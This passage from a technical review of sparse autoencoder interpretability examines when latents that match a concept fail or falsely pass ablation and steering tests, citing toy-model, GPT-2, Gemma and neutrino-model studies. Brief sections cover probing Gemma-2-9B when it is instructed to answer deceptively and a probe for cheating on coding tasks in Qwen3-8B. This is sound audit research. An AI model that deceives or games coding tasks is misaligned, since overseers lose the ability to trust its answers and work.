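Testing a random sample of the low-ranked latents helps estimate how many the ranking missed. If the tester ablates 50 of them and none reaches the pass mark, the share of low-ranked latents that would reach it is probably below 6%, at 95% confidence. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, more than 900 could still pass.

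## Latents that match a concept but fail the test

Few studies apply both criteria to the same latents. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so a failed ablation may only mean that the researcher paired the latent with the wrong concept. In July 2026, Bal avoided this problem by building an artificial model whose features were known in advance.

### A census in a model with known features

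The model compresses 32 input features, x, into an activation of 8 numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in h, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs, and the training loss gives each feature less weight than the one before it. The trained model dropped the ten lowest-weighted features and represented the other 22 well.

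Bal trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent values, on h with 128 latents. The good SAE keeps 4 values. The other keeps 13, which Bal chose because that setting had recovered the features badly. Each feature's match is the latent with the closest decoder column. By the usual rule, the feature counts as recovered if the cosine between them is at least 0.90 in either direction.

Bal then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature, ablated the matched latent and measured how much the feature's output fell. A match is "causally inert" if the latent fires on none of the 500 inputs.

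| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Degraded SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Cosines of the inert matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 107.0 to 167.4 | 22.0 to 105.9 |

Most of the matching latents did well in the intervention test, but five were inert. Some of those five were among the closest matches in the table, so raising the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would have removed only one of them.

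Among latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. Bal concludes that cosine is least reliable in bad dictionaries, where auditors most need it. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only one dictionary of each kind and about 20 latents in each.

### Where the 77% came from

Bal's abstract wrongly reports a much higher figure for the degraded SAE: up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar are inert. The 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired. Each feature is matched to its closest latent, however far away, so a match can fall below the bar. Only about 11% of the features in that run, or two or three of the 22, cleared 0.90. So at most three of the 17 inert matches could have been above the bar, and the paper identifies only one, at 0.92.

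Bal's forum post about the result, mohamed_bal (2026), *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, is worded more carefully in its text, which describes 17 of 22 features that "matched", including one at 0.92. Its title still says that 77% of "recovered" features fail.

The table above comes from a later run with a stricter software set-up, which trained new SAEs. The degraded SAE recovered 82% of the features in this run, compared with 11% before. Bal explains that the new set-up converges to different weights, but the change is far larger than the standard deviation of six percentage points across the original three training runs. The two degraded SAEs are best treated as different dictionaries, and the 17% from the later run is the only usable estimate of how often a match above 0.90 was inert in a degraded SAE.

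### Opposite features on one axis

All five inert matches in the table have the same cause. When two features rarely occur together, the model can save space by giving them opposite directions. Suppose feature A writes (1, 0) and feature B writes (−1, 0). If only B is present, the model's output layer computes −1 for A, which ReLU turns into 0, and 1 for B, so both outputs are right. The arrangement fails only when A and B occur together and cancel out.

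Suppose the SAE has a latent whose encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0). The latent's value is 1 when A is present. When B is present, the encoder computes −1 and sets it to 0. The cosine between the latent and B is −1, which a rule that ignores the sign scores as a perfect match. The rule therefore counts the latent as recovering both A and B, although the latent fires only for A.

In Bal's good SAE, latent 78 was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, whose directions were nearly opposite (cosine −0.9998). The latent fired on every input with feature 1, and ablating it had a specificity of 535, but it never fired on feature 8. Better training does not help, because the more closely the latent's direction matches feature 1's, the closer its cosine with feature 8 gets to −1.

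Bal calls this structural inertness. The five cases involve only three pairs of features, because two of the pairs appear in both SAEs. A toy model with more opposite pairs would therefore give a higher rate of inert matches.

A tester could have rejected all five matches without intervention, either by requiring a positive cosine or by checking whether the latent fires. Matching by F1 would also have excluded them, because a latent that never fires on a concept has zero recall. Bal's census is therefore strong evidence against matching on decoder direction alone, but it shows much less about latents matched by their activations.

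Real dictionaries may also handle opposite directions differently. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that fire on a large share of tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma models. Most of them, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens, had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights, so the SAE used two latents for one axis. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports that these pairs disappear when the SAE's activation function allows negative values, as expected if a single latent can then cover both directions.

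With two latents per axis, each side has one that can fire, and a tester who takes the sign into account will find it. However, these results concern frequent features, and each of Bal's features appeared in only 5% of inputs, so rare opposite concepts in a real model might still share a latent.

### Losing the TopK competition

A latent can also point in the right direction and receive a positive value, but still be set to zero by TopK. Suppose k is 4 and the five highest values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.49. TopK sets the fifth to zero, although it is only 0.01 below the fourth. If at least k other latents have higher values whenever the feature is present, the matched latent never fires on it.

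Bal calls this competitive inertness and considers it the main cause of the 17 inert matches in the earlier run. The evidence for that is thin, because Bal separated the two causes only in the later run, where all five inert matches in the table were opposite features. The only competitive case appeared when Bal repeated the run on a Windows build of the same software, which rounds numbers slightly differently. The degraded SAE then had 19 matches above the bar and 4 inert ones. The additional inert match had a cosine of 0.924.

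The earlier run's inert latents also have a simpler possible explanation. Most had cosines below 0.90, so many may have been poor matches that we wouldn't expect to fire on the feature.

A tester can detect opposite matches by checking the dictionary's weights for one latent matched to two features with opposite signs. To detect competition, the tester has to run the encoder on examples of the concept, because competition depends on which other latents are active on each input.

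### Steering with a latent that never fires

Ablating the five inert latents had no effect, but steering with them worked very well. When Bal forced each latent to a negative value on inputs without the feature, the feature's output rose 143 to 310 times as much as the others moved on average. The medians for all the recovered features in the two SAEs were 37.7 and 16.9. Bal therefore distinguishes read-inert latents, which never fire for the feature, from write-inert latents, which don't affect the feature when pushed along their direction. The five are only read-inert.

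In the example above, clamping the latent at −1 adds (−1, 0) to the activation, which is exactly what feature B writes. But the encoder can never output −1, so this tests the direction and not the latent, as with the negative clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet. Clamping the latent at zero, its value when B is present, does nothing. An early version of Bal's code made this mistake on a test model and measured an effect of exactly zero. A positive clamp would write feature A instead.

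Steering is also easy in the toy model because its output layer reads each feature along the same direction the feature is written in, so adding any vector close to that direction raises the feature's output. In a language model, many layers may lie between the latent and the answer, so a close geometric match doesn't guarantee that steering with the latent will change the answer.

### Seven matches in GPT-2 small

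Bal then applied the same test to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts from fields such as geography, law and beekeeping. For each concept, Bal used eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and took the difference between the two average activations as the concept's direction. Because this direction is only an estimate, Bal lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5.

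Seven of the 83 concepts had a match above that threshold, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. That is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 58%, so the true rate for this SAE could be lower than in either toy dictionary or several times as high.

Bal also recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so the inert latent might have fired at an earlier token, as many latents did in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

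The results for the other 76 concepts suggest that the matching itself may be unreliable. One latent was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines of both signs and absolute values between 0.30 and 0.70. Two more latents were each the closest match for five concepts. Bal suggests several explanations, including that a latent responds to many subjects or that the estimated directions are flawed. Flawed directions seem quite likely with only 16 prompts per concept, and Bal found more of these shared matches after adding prompts written from a template.

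### Splitting a truth probe into latents

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two criteria on a concept closer to the concerns of a safety audit. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". A linear probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers asked whether the latents behind the probe's score also influenced the model's answer.

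If w is the probe's direction, its score is approximately a sum over the SAE's latents:

w·h ≈ Σ z_i (w·d_i)

They first ranked the 16,384 latents by the size of w·d_i, which measures how well each decoder column aligns with the probe. A second ranking used the gradient of the model's own margin, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The top 200 latents in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give two or three. From these rankings they built three sets of equal size:

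- The shared set contains the latents near the top of both rankings.
- The probe-only set contains the latents best aligned with the probe, leaving out those near the top of the gradient ranking.
- The random set is drawn from the remaining latents.

The researchers ablated each set and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". They interpreted a flip only if the model still answered with one of those two words, a condition they call a coherence gate, and all the answers met it. With 16 latents per set, ablating the shared set flipped 13% of answers, the probe-only set 6% and the random set 1%. Ablating 54 shared latents flipped 27%.

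The gate is easy to pass, because a model that no longer processes the statement correctly can still output "True". Two other measurements make general damage a less likely explanation for the flipped answers. Ablating the shared set removed only 5.7% of the activation's length, while ablating the 16 latents best aligned with the probe removed 13.9% and flipped fewer answers. Ablating the shared set also changed the next-token probabilities only modestly.

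The random set is a weak control because Tiwari and colleagues matched it for the number of latents but not for how often or how strongly they fire. The probe-only set is a better comparison. The gap between the shared and probe-only sets narrowed on statements the researchers had not used for the rankings, where the rates were 12.2% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

### Alignment multiplied by activation

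Ranking by w·d_i leaves out z_i, the latent's activation. A latent with w·d = 0.9 that fires at 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, whereas one with w·d = 0.2 that fires at 5 adds 1.0. Tiwari and colleagues therefore made another selection that takes both factors into account. They gave each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to reproduce the probe's score with as few latents as possible. The 16 latents with the highest weights included only 3 of the 16 best aligned with the probe. These are the average results over five runs of 600 statements each:

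| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Shared set | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Alignment only | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Gradient only | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The activation-aware selection flipped almost three times as many answers as alignment alone, close to the 18.1% flipped by removing the probe's whole direction from the activation. It is a correlational criterion, since it doesn't use the model's answers or gradients, but it found more influential latents than any of the other criteria. Much of the gap between reading a concept and causing behaviour therefore came from ignoring how strongly the latents fire, so the gap is less general than the study's title suggests.

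The same omission may explain why gradients did poorly. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the gradient alone, so a latent could reach the top without firing. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the edit.

The flips also don't show that the latents carry truth. In one run of 800 statements, ablating the shared set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The paper treats this imbalance as a sign of consistent causal control. But the unmodified model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so the flip rates were 12% and 4%, a ratio of about 3 to 1 instead of 21 to 1. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Latents that simply favour the word "True" could produce this pattern.

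Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe for cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, and found the SAE unsuitable because its reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. The rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 selected latents flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when they applied the probe to the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when they applied it to the model's activation. A tester can measure how much of the margin the reconstruction preserves before ablating anything.

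### Latents that fire without affecting the output

Both comparisons so far mainly show the weakness of matching by direction. A latent that fires reliably on its concept but has no effect is a harder case for the correlational criterion. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, the 2024 study of models trained on artificial grammars, reports two early examples. One latent fired only on adjectives, but clamping it at values from minus its maximum to plus its maximum hardly changed the mix of adjectives, nouns and verbs in the output. Another fired when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part, but clamping it didn't change how many parts the model wrote.

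The most thorough example is *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model that estimates the direction of particles from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. One latent fired on bright events with little noise, and its activation was higher on such an event than on a dim, noisy one 91% of the time. It still separated the two kinds after the researchers matched events for total light, particle direction and other properties.

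Setting this latent to zero increased the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for control latents that fire about as often. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the estimate by 56 degrees. The part of the model that computes the direction takes only this activation as input, so the information could not have reached it by another route.

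Other latents might have supplied the same information, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed 194 latents with similar response patterns at once. This had no effect in three of four SAEs either. In the fourth, it changed the output by about 10 degrees, which they attribute to the reconstruction's dependence on one latent in the group.

They also found a latent that failed their matching test because it did not cleanly separate bright events from dim ones, although its average activation rose with brightness. Setting it to zero still increased the error by 11 to 15 degrees. Raising it above its normal value also did damage, so it does not act as a brightness control. It seems to keep the activation in a form that the rest of the model can use.

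The researchers then trained a second output on the same activation to predict the size of the direction error. This output did depend on the latent for bright, clean events. The latent matched the concept equally well in both cases, but it failed the test for the first output and passed it for the second.

### Match and effect in one table

Crossing the two criteria puts every latent in one of four groups:

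| | Changes the readout | Does not change the readout |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the concept** | The latent fires on the concept, and later layers use the direction it writes | The latent never fires, because it points the opposite way or loses the TopK competition; or it fires, but the readout doesn't depend on what it writes |
| **Does not match** | The latent supports the activation in general, or fires on tokens that the matching rule doesn't read | The latent is inactive on the test inputs, or writes something unrelated to the readout |

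A driving model provides an example of the top left cell. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which latents responded most. Increasing those latents directly generally changed braking in the direction that the response to the images predicted. This agreement may not extend to latents that responded less strongly.

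Latents can fall in the top right cell for different reasons. An opposite match is a matching error, which a tester can correct by checking the sign. The neutrino latent is a correct match for a concept that this readout doesn't use. Redundancy can also put a latent in this cell. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that ablating one latent underestimates its family's role when others carry the same information.

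Whether a latent fails the test also depends on the readout and the inputs. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) argues that a direction's causal influence varies with context.

### Which rates carry over

The published rates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless:

| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, good SAE | Matches at cosine 0.90 that never fire | 2 of 22 |
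| Toy model, degraded SAE | Matches at cosine 0.90 that never fire | 3 of 18 |
| GPT-2 small | Matches at cosine 0.5 that never fire | 1 of 7 |
| Truth probe, Gemma-2-9B | Answers that flip when 16 selected latents are ablated | 5.4% to 17.6% |
| Single-word latents, six models | Latents whose ablation changes the word's logit by more than 0.1 | 9% to 58%, by type of word |
| Refusal latents, several models | Latents selected by activation that pass an output-score filter | 25% to 100% |

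The first three rows count failures to fire, so they leave out latents that fire but have no effect. The truth-probe row counts answers rather than latents, so it cannot show how many of the 16 latents mattered.

Cho and colleagues report the single-word figures, which cover by far the most latents. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents for numbers, 38% for function words such as "the", 13% for nouns and 9% for abbreviations. The effect also varied with the dictionary: on Gemma-3-1B, it was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of SAEs and in 18 of 25 with another.

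The refusal figures come from *Look Before You Steer*, which selected 300 latents per condition by how differently they fired on two kinds of prompt. A filter based on output scores kept as few as 75 in one condition and all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a study by Tan and colleagues, AI agents searched dictionaries for latents. Several agents found latents that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of these steered reliably. By contrast, the latents that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to tagged topics steered well even without a causal filter.

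None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the failure rate for another model, dictionary or matching rule. Even the difference between Bal's two SAEs (3 of 18 versus 2 of 22) could easily be due to chance. The mechanisms generalize better than the rates. Any encoder that blocks negative values can produce an inert match if the tester ignores the sign, and any matching rule that leaves out activation can favour latents that hardly fire.

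A tester who needs a failure rate has to measure it on the dictionary being tested. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen matches fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 13% to 29%. That is precise enough to distinguish an occasional problem from one that affects most matches, but the estimate applies only to the matching rule and readout used in the test.

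## When a failed test does not show the concept is missing

Suppose a tester ablates the latent matched to French, and French words still score higher than the alternatives. This is evidence that the model can do without that latent on the tested inputs, but it does not show that the latent plays no part in an ordinary run or that the dictionary lacks the concept. Several other conditions produce the same result, and most leave a sign the tester can look for.

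### Two latents that can each do the job

Suppose latents A and B both write "France" into the activation, and a later layer gives "Paris" a lead over other cities of

lead = 4 × min(1, z_A + z_B)

The layer stops responding once the two values add up to 1. This table shows the lead on two texts:

| Latents ablated | Lead when z_A = 1, z_B = 1 | Lead when z_A = 1, z_B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
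| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

On the first text, both latents fail a removal test, although ablating them together eliminates the lead. On the second, ablating A lowers the lead by 2, and B appears useless. When latents are redundant, ablating them together lowers the lead by more than the sum of the separate drops. The excess is 4 on the first text and 2 on the second, and it would be 0 if the two effects were additive.

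*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" sentences. Three attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) normally help the model produce the right name. Removing the three heads lowered that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

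A ranking based on the intact model may never find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Their remedy is to remove the main components first and see which others become more important:

growth = effect of ablating B after A is gone − effect of ablating B alone

On the first text above, B's growth is 4 − 0 = 4. With 200 candidates, this takes about 400 runs per prompt, whereas trying every pair would take 19,900.

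In GPT-2, growth ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, however, growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair that each head actually provided.

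For SAE latents, the natural group to ablate is the latents that have similar decoder columns or fire on the same examples. Ablating a larger group does more damage whatever it contains, so the test needs matched control groups. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that a few of their random control groups did far more damage than the rest, which raised the mean well above the median, so a tester should report both. In most of their SAEs, removing the whole family of related latents also had no effect, so redundancy within that family is unlikely to explain the failed test there.

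The result of ablating a group of latents also depends on which latents are in the group. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained SAEs on a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Ablating the most active latents did no more damage than ablating the same number of random ones. The paper concludes that the SAE does not localise the model's computation, but ranking latents by activation may have been a poor way to choose which ones to ablate.

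The share of latents that look redundant varies by dictionary. When Cho and colleagues ablated single-word latents, the word roughly kept its rank for 96% to 98% of latents in LlamaScope dictionaries, but for only 62% to 71% in the GemmaScope dictionaries for two Gemma-2 models. They interpret high figures as redundancy, but a latent that writes very little would give the same result. Ablating latents one at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

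Some researchers avoid the problem by steering. *Many Are My Names* reports that ablating one latent rarely changed behaviour that the study had already linked to it, and uses positive and negative steering instead. An insertion test can reveal a redundant latent, but a pass does not change the ablation result, which is that the model does not need the latent to produce the behaviour.

### Later layers that compensate

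In self-repair, later parts of the model change their output after an ablation and make up some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* described this in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter language model, where ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more to the answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text:

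self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head adds to the logit without going through later layers. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that this repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

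Part of the repair happens without any backup, because the model rescales its final activation to a standard size before computing the logits. Ablation often shrinks the activation, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rescaling multiplies the remainder by 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

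Researchers disagree about what the compensating parts do before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe backups that stay inactive until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is always present, as a fixed response to the main component's signal.

They gave four models true-or-false questions. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved those neurons between their value on a statement and their value on its opposite, and measured how much each later component r then contributed to the right answer:

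E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is 1 for the neurons' normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite statement's value. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1.5. At λ = 1, the component contributes −0.5, so it works against the right answer. At λ = 0, where the main signal is gone, it contributes +1, which offsets 1.5 of the loss.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as compensation requires. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Another smooth curve might fit too, but the result counts against a backup that switches on only after a failure, which would produce a flat line and then a jump.

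The GPT-2 results are compatible with this account. The backup heads were already adding 0.57 to the right name's lead before the ablation. They added 1.68 after it, and their contribution rose as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads.

If compensation is proportional to the loss, a weaker ablation will not avoid it, because both shrink together. Freezing the suspected compensators at their outputs from the unmodified run works better. When Gong and colleagues did this to the eight known backups, the lead fell by a further 0.57. But freezing every later component would leave only the latent's direct effect on the logits, so a latent that works through later layers would seem to do nothing.

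These experiments all ablated attention heads or neurons. Nobody should assume that the same amount of repair follows the removal of one SAE latent.

### Concepts spread over several latents

A removal test can also fail because the tester ablated only part of the concept. Suppose a dictionary splits French into separate latents for news, recipes and dialogue. If few of the test sentences come from news, ablating the news latent barely lowers the average readout.

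Splitting is easy to detect when the tester has labelled texts. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual check for latents that detect a word's first letter, which counts a letter as split if adding another latent to the classifier raises its F1 by more than 0.03. The tester can then ablate all the parts together. Similarly, when comparing ablations across two SAEs trained on the same layer, Li tries replacements built from several latents as well as the single best match, because no single latent can match one that the second SAE has split.

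Absorption leaves less predictable gaps. For example, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on the word "short", so ablating it there does nothing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains how to distinguish absorption from hedging, where an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one. In absorption, the general latent's decoder still points along the concept, but its encoder excludes the specific case. Hedging distorts the encoder and decoder in the same way. Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries and hedging in narrower ones, so changing the dictionary's size may only replace one problem with the other.

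The two standard measures of absorption can disagree. The projection measure splits the activation's component along the concept's direction into contributions from each latent, to find one dominant latent other than the main one. The older, ablation-based measure estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's answer, to find one that the model uses in place of the main latent.

Most work on absorption has used spelling tasks. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak applied both measures to whether a word is capitalised. The projection measure flagged absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation-based measure flagged none of 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

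Gemma-2-9B judged capitalisation with 91% accuracy, so the zero is not due to the model's inability to do the task. The measure can also detect absorption at that layer, where it found a rate of 4.5% for spelling. The evidence that the projection measure over-reports is weaker, because its 95% confidence interval (7.7% to 19.1%) slightly overlaps the interval for random directions (1.4% to 8.1%). Capitalisation was also the only non-spelling property with enough tokens for a reliable test.

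When a capitalisation latent fails a removal test, these results make it unlikely that a single other latent is substituting for it, but they do not show that the concept is missing. The post suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents. Ablating those latents together would test this.

### The wrong layer, token or readout

By the SAE's layer, the model may already have copied the country from the word "France" to the last token of the prompt. Ablating a latent at "France" would then have no effect on the answer, even if the latent represents the country well.

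To check for this, the tester can replace the whole activation at the same layer and token with the activation from a matching prompt about Germany. If the model still answers "Paris", editing a France latent there is unlikely to change the answer, and the tester should try another layer or token. If the model answers "Berlin", the location is suitable, and the failed test is stronger evidence that the latent does not carry the concept. Replacing the whole activation with its average served the same purpose in the neutrino study.

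Zero-ablation should also cover every token. Guo and colleagues found that ablating latents only at the last token can miss those that fire only on earlier tokens.

The final logits may also be too many layers away from an early latent to show what it does. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues' early-layer ablations changed the word's logit much less than their late-layer ones, but caused 7 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. Part of that gap exists because an early layer has more layers after it. If an early latent fails the test on the final logits, the tester should still check whether the next few layers respond.

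Some readouts cannot move in the expected direction. Bal measured zero effect from an edit in the wrong direction because the output was already at its minimum. Accuracy has a milder version of this problem, so the tester should also check a continuous readout, such as the difference between two logits.

### Effects that change with the context

One latent can affect the prediction of different words in different prompts. To study this, Hoang and colleagues ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changed. Each ablation gives a vector of these changes, and they call a latent's set of vectors its effect cloud.

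They scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and take the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ v_i · v_k, summed over all i ≠ k

Here v_i is the scaled vector for context i, and n is the number of contexts. C is 1 if every ablation changes the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. Opposite effects lower C. For example, if two vectors point one way and two point exactly the other way, C is −1/3.

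A latent needs a C of at least 0.80 to count as having one consistent direction. For latents below that threshold, the researchers check whether the vectors follow a simple pattern, such as lying mostly within a few dimensions.

One study compared two groups of latents in three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The first group, found by an intervention-based search, helps determine which country the model gives for a city. The second group contains latents that were active on nearly every example of copying, labelling, rule completion or translation.

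| Latents | Number with enough data | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No defined pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Country facts, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Country facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
| Copying, rules and similar tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |

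The last row counts a latent once for each task that selected it. Some rows add up to slightly less than 100% because a few latents showed other patterns.

Almost no latent in either group had one consistent direction. The clearest difference is that 14% to 36% of the fact latents had effects within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the others. Hoang and colleagues describe the second group's effects as overwhelmingly diffuse. That is true of 74 of the 80 latents with a defined pattern, but most of the group's 239 latents had no defined pattern. The two groups were selected by different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

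A latent that helps with copying should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so averaging its effect on a single fixed word can hide it almost completely. Suppose 64 prompts each copy a different word, and ablation lowers only the copied word's logit, by 1. If the readout is always the logit of "apple", the effect is 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other 63, an average of about 0.016. If the readout is the logit of the word copied in each prompt, the average is 1.

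Effects of opposite sign on different prompts can also cancel in the average. The mean absolute change avoids this, but random disturbance raises it too, so the tester has to compare it with matched controls. Averaging separately within each kind of prompt also helps, provided the tester chooses the groups before seeing the effects.

A test that looks for a fixed direction can miss an effect. None of the nine TopK latents for the labelling task had a consistent direction: five had no defined pattern, three were diffuse and one had effects within a few dimensions. Yet ablating all nine together cut accuracy to 18.4%. The effect showed up in accuracy because accuracy is scored against the right answer to each prompt.

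### Before recording "absent"

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can make the others unnecessary:

1. Confirm that the latent fires on the test inputs, at the tokens being edited.
2. Replace the whole activation at that location with one from a contrasting prompt. If the readout doesn't move, change the layer, token or readout before testing more latents.
3. Look at the effect on each prompt separately, using the right answer for that prompt as the readout.
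4. Ablate the latent together with its likely substitutes: latents with similar decoder columns, latents that fire on the examples it misses, and latents whose effects grow once it is gone. Compare the result with matched groups.
5. Repeat the ablation with suspected compensators frozen at their normal outputs.
6. Remove the concept's direction, as estimated by a probe, from the SAE's reconstruction and from the reconstruction error separately. If only the second removal changes the behaviour, the model probably uses information that the dictionary failed to capture.

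If the first two checks succeed and the others find no effect, the tester can record that none of the latents or groups tested in this dictionary affected the readout on these inputs. Concluding that the concept is absent from the dictionary also requires a search for latents outside the original shortlist. Even that search would not show that the concept is absent from the model, because the model may use it at another layer or in a form that neither the SAE nor a linear probe can detect.

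## When a passed test does not show the latent carries the concept

An intervention test can give a false pass, in which the readout moves as predicted but not because of anything the latent does in an ordinary run. This can happen when the edit is very strong or when the tester searches for the edit that moves the readout most.

### Edits that swamp the activation

Suppose the activations at some layer have a length of about 100, and a latent never rises above 20 on ordinary text. Its decoder column has length 1, so clamping the latent at c where it was silent adds a vector of length c. If that vector is perpendicular to the activation, the combined length is √(100² + c²). The model rescales its activations before using them, so the original activation counts for less as the edit grows:

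| Latent clamped at | Length of the edit | Weight left to the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Its maximum | 20 | 98% |
| 5 × maximum | 100 | 71% |
| 10 × maximum | 200 | 45% |

When a tester steers with a latent at ten times its maximum activation, later layers receive more of the latent's direction than of the original activation. If that direction raises the logits of a few words, the model may write those words whatever the text is about. It may also repeat them, because the tester adds the same vector at every token. Arad and colleagues got "school school school" from strong steering, and that output would pass a test that counts words about school.

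A strong edit can also make a latent pass a test for a neighbouring concept. Suppose the France latent's decoder column has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for the French language. Clamping the latent at its maximum of 20 moves the activation by 4 along the language direction. Clamping it at five times the maximum moves the activation by 20, which may be as far as a real French sentence moves it. The model could then switch to French, although the France latent never has this effect at its normal values.

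### An effect through an unused pathway

Even an edit of ordinary size can produce the right output in the wrong way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches an activation along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are the activations on prompts A and B, the patch changes h_B to

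h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

An intervention can set the component of prompt B's activation along a direction v to its value for prompt A and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then answers B as if it were A, that result alone does not show that v carries whatever differs between the prompts.

The patched direction v may be a mixture of two directions that do nothing in an ordinary run. One is disconnected, meaning that the activation's value along it differs between the prompts but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, meaning that a change in the value along it would change the output, but the value is the same on both prompts. Patching along v takes the difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one, which can change the output.

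Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant, so only the third carries x to the output. Let v be an equal mixture of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The table shows what happens when we patch from input 5 into input 1, and when we remove v altogether:

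| Run | Hidden units | Contribution of unit 2 | Contribution of unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along v | (3, 2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, v removed | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

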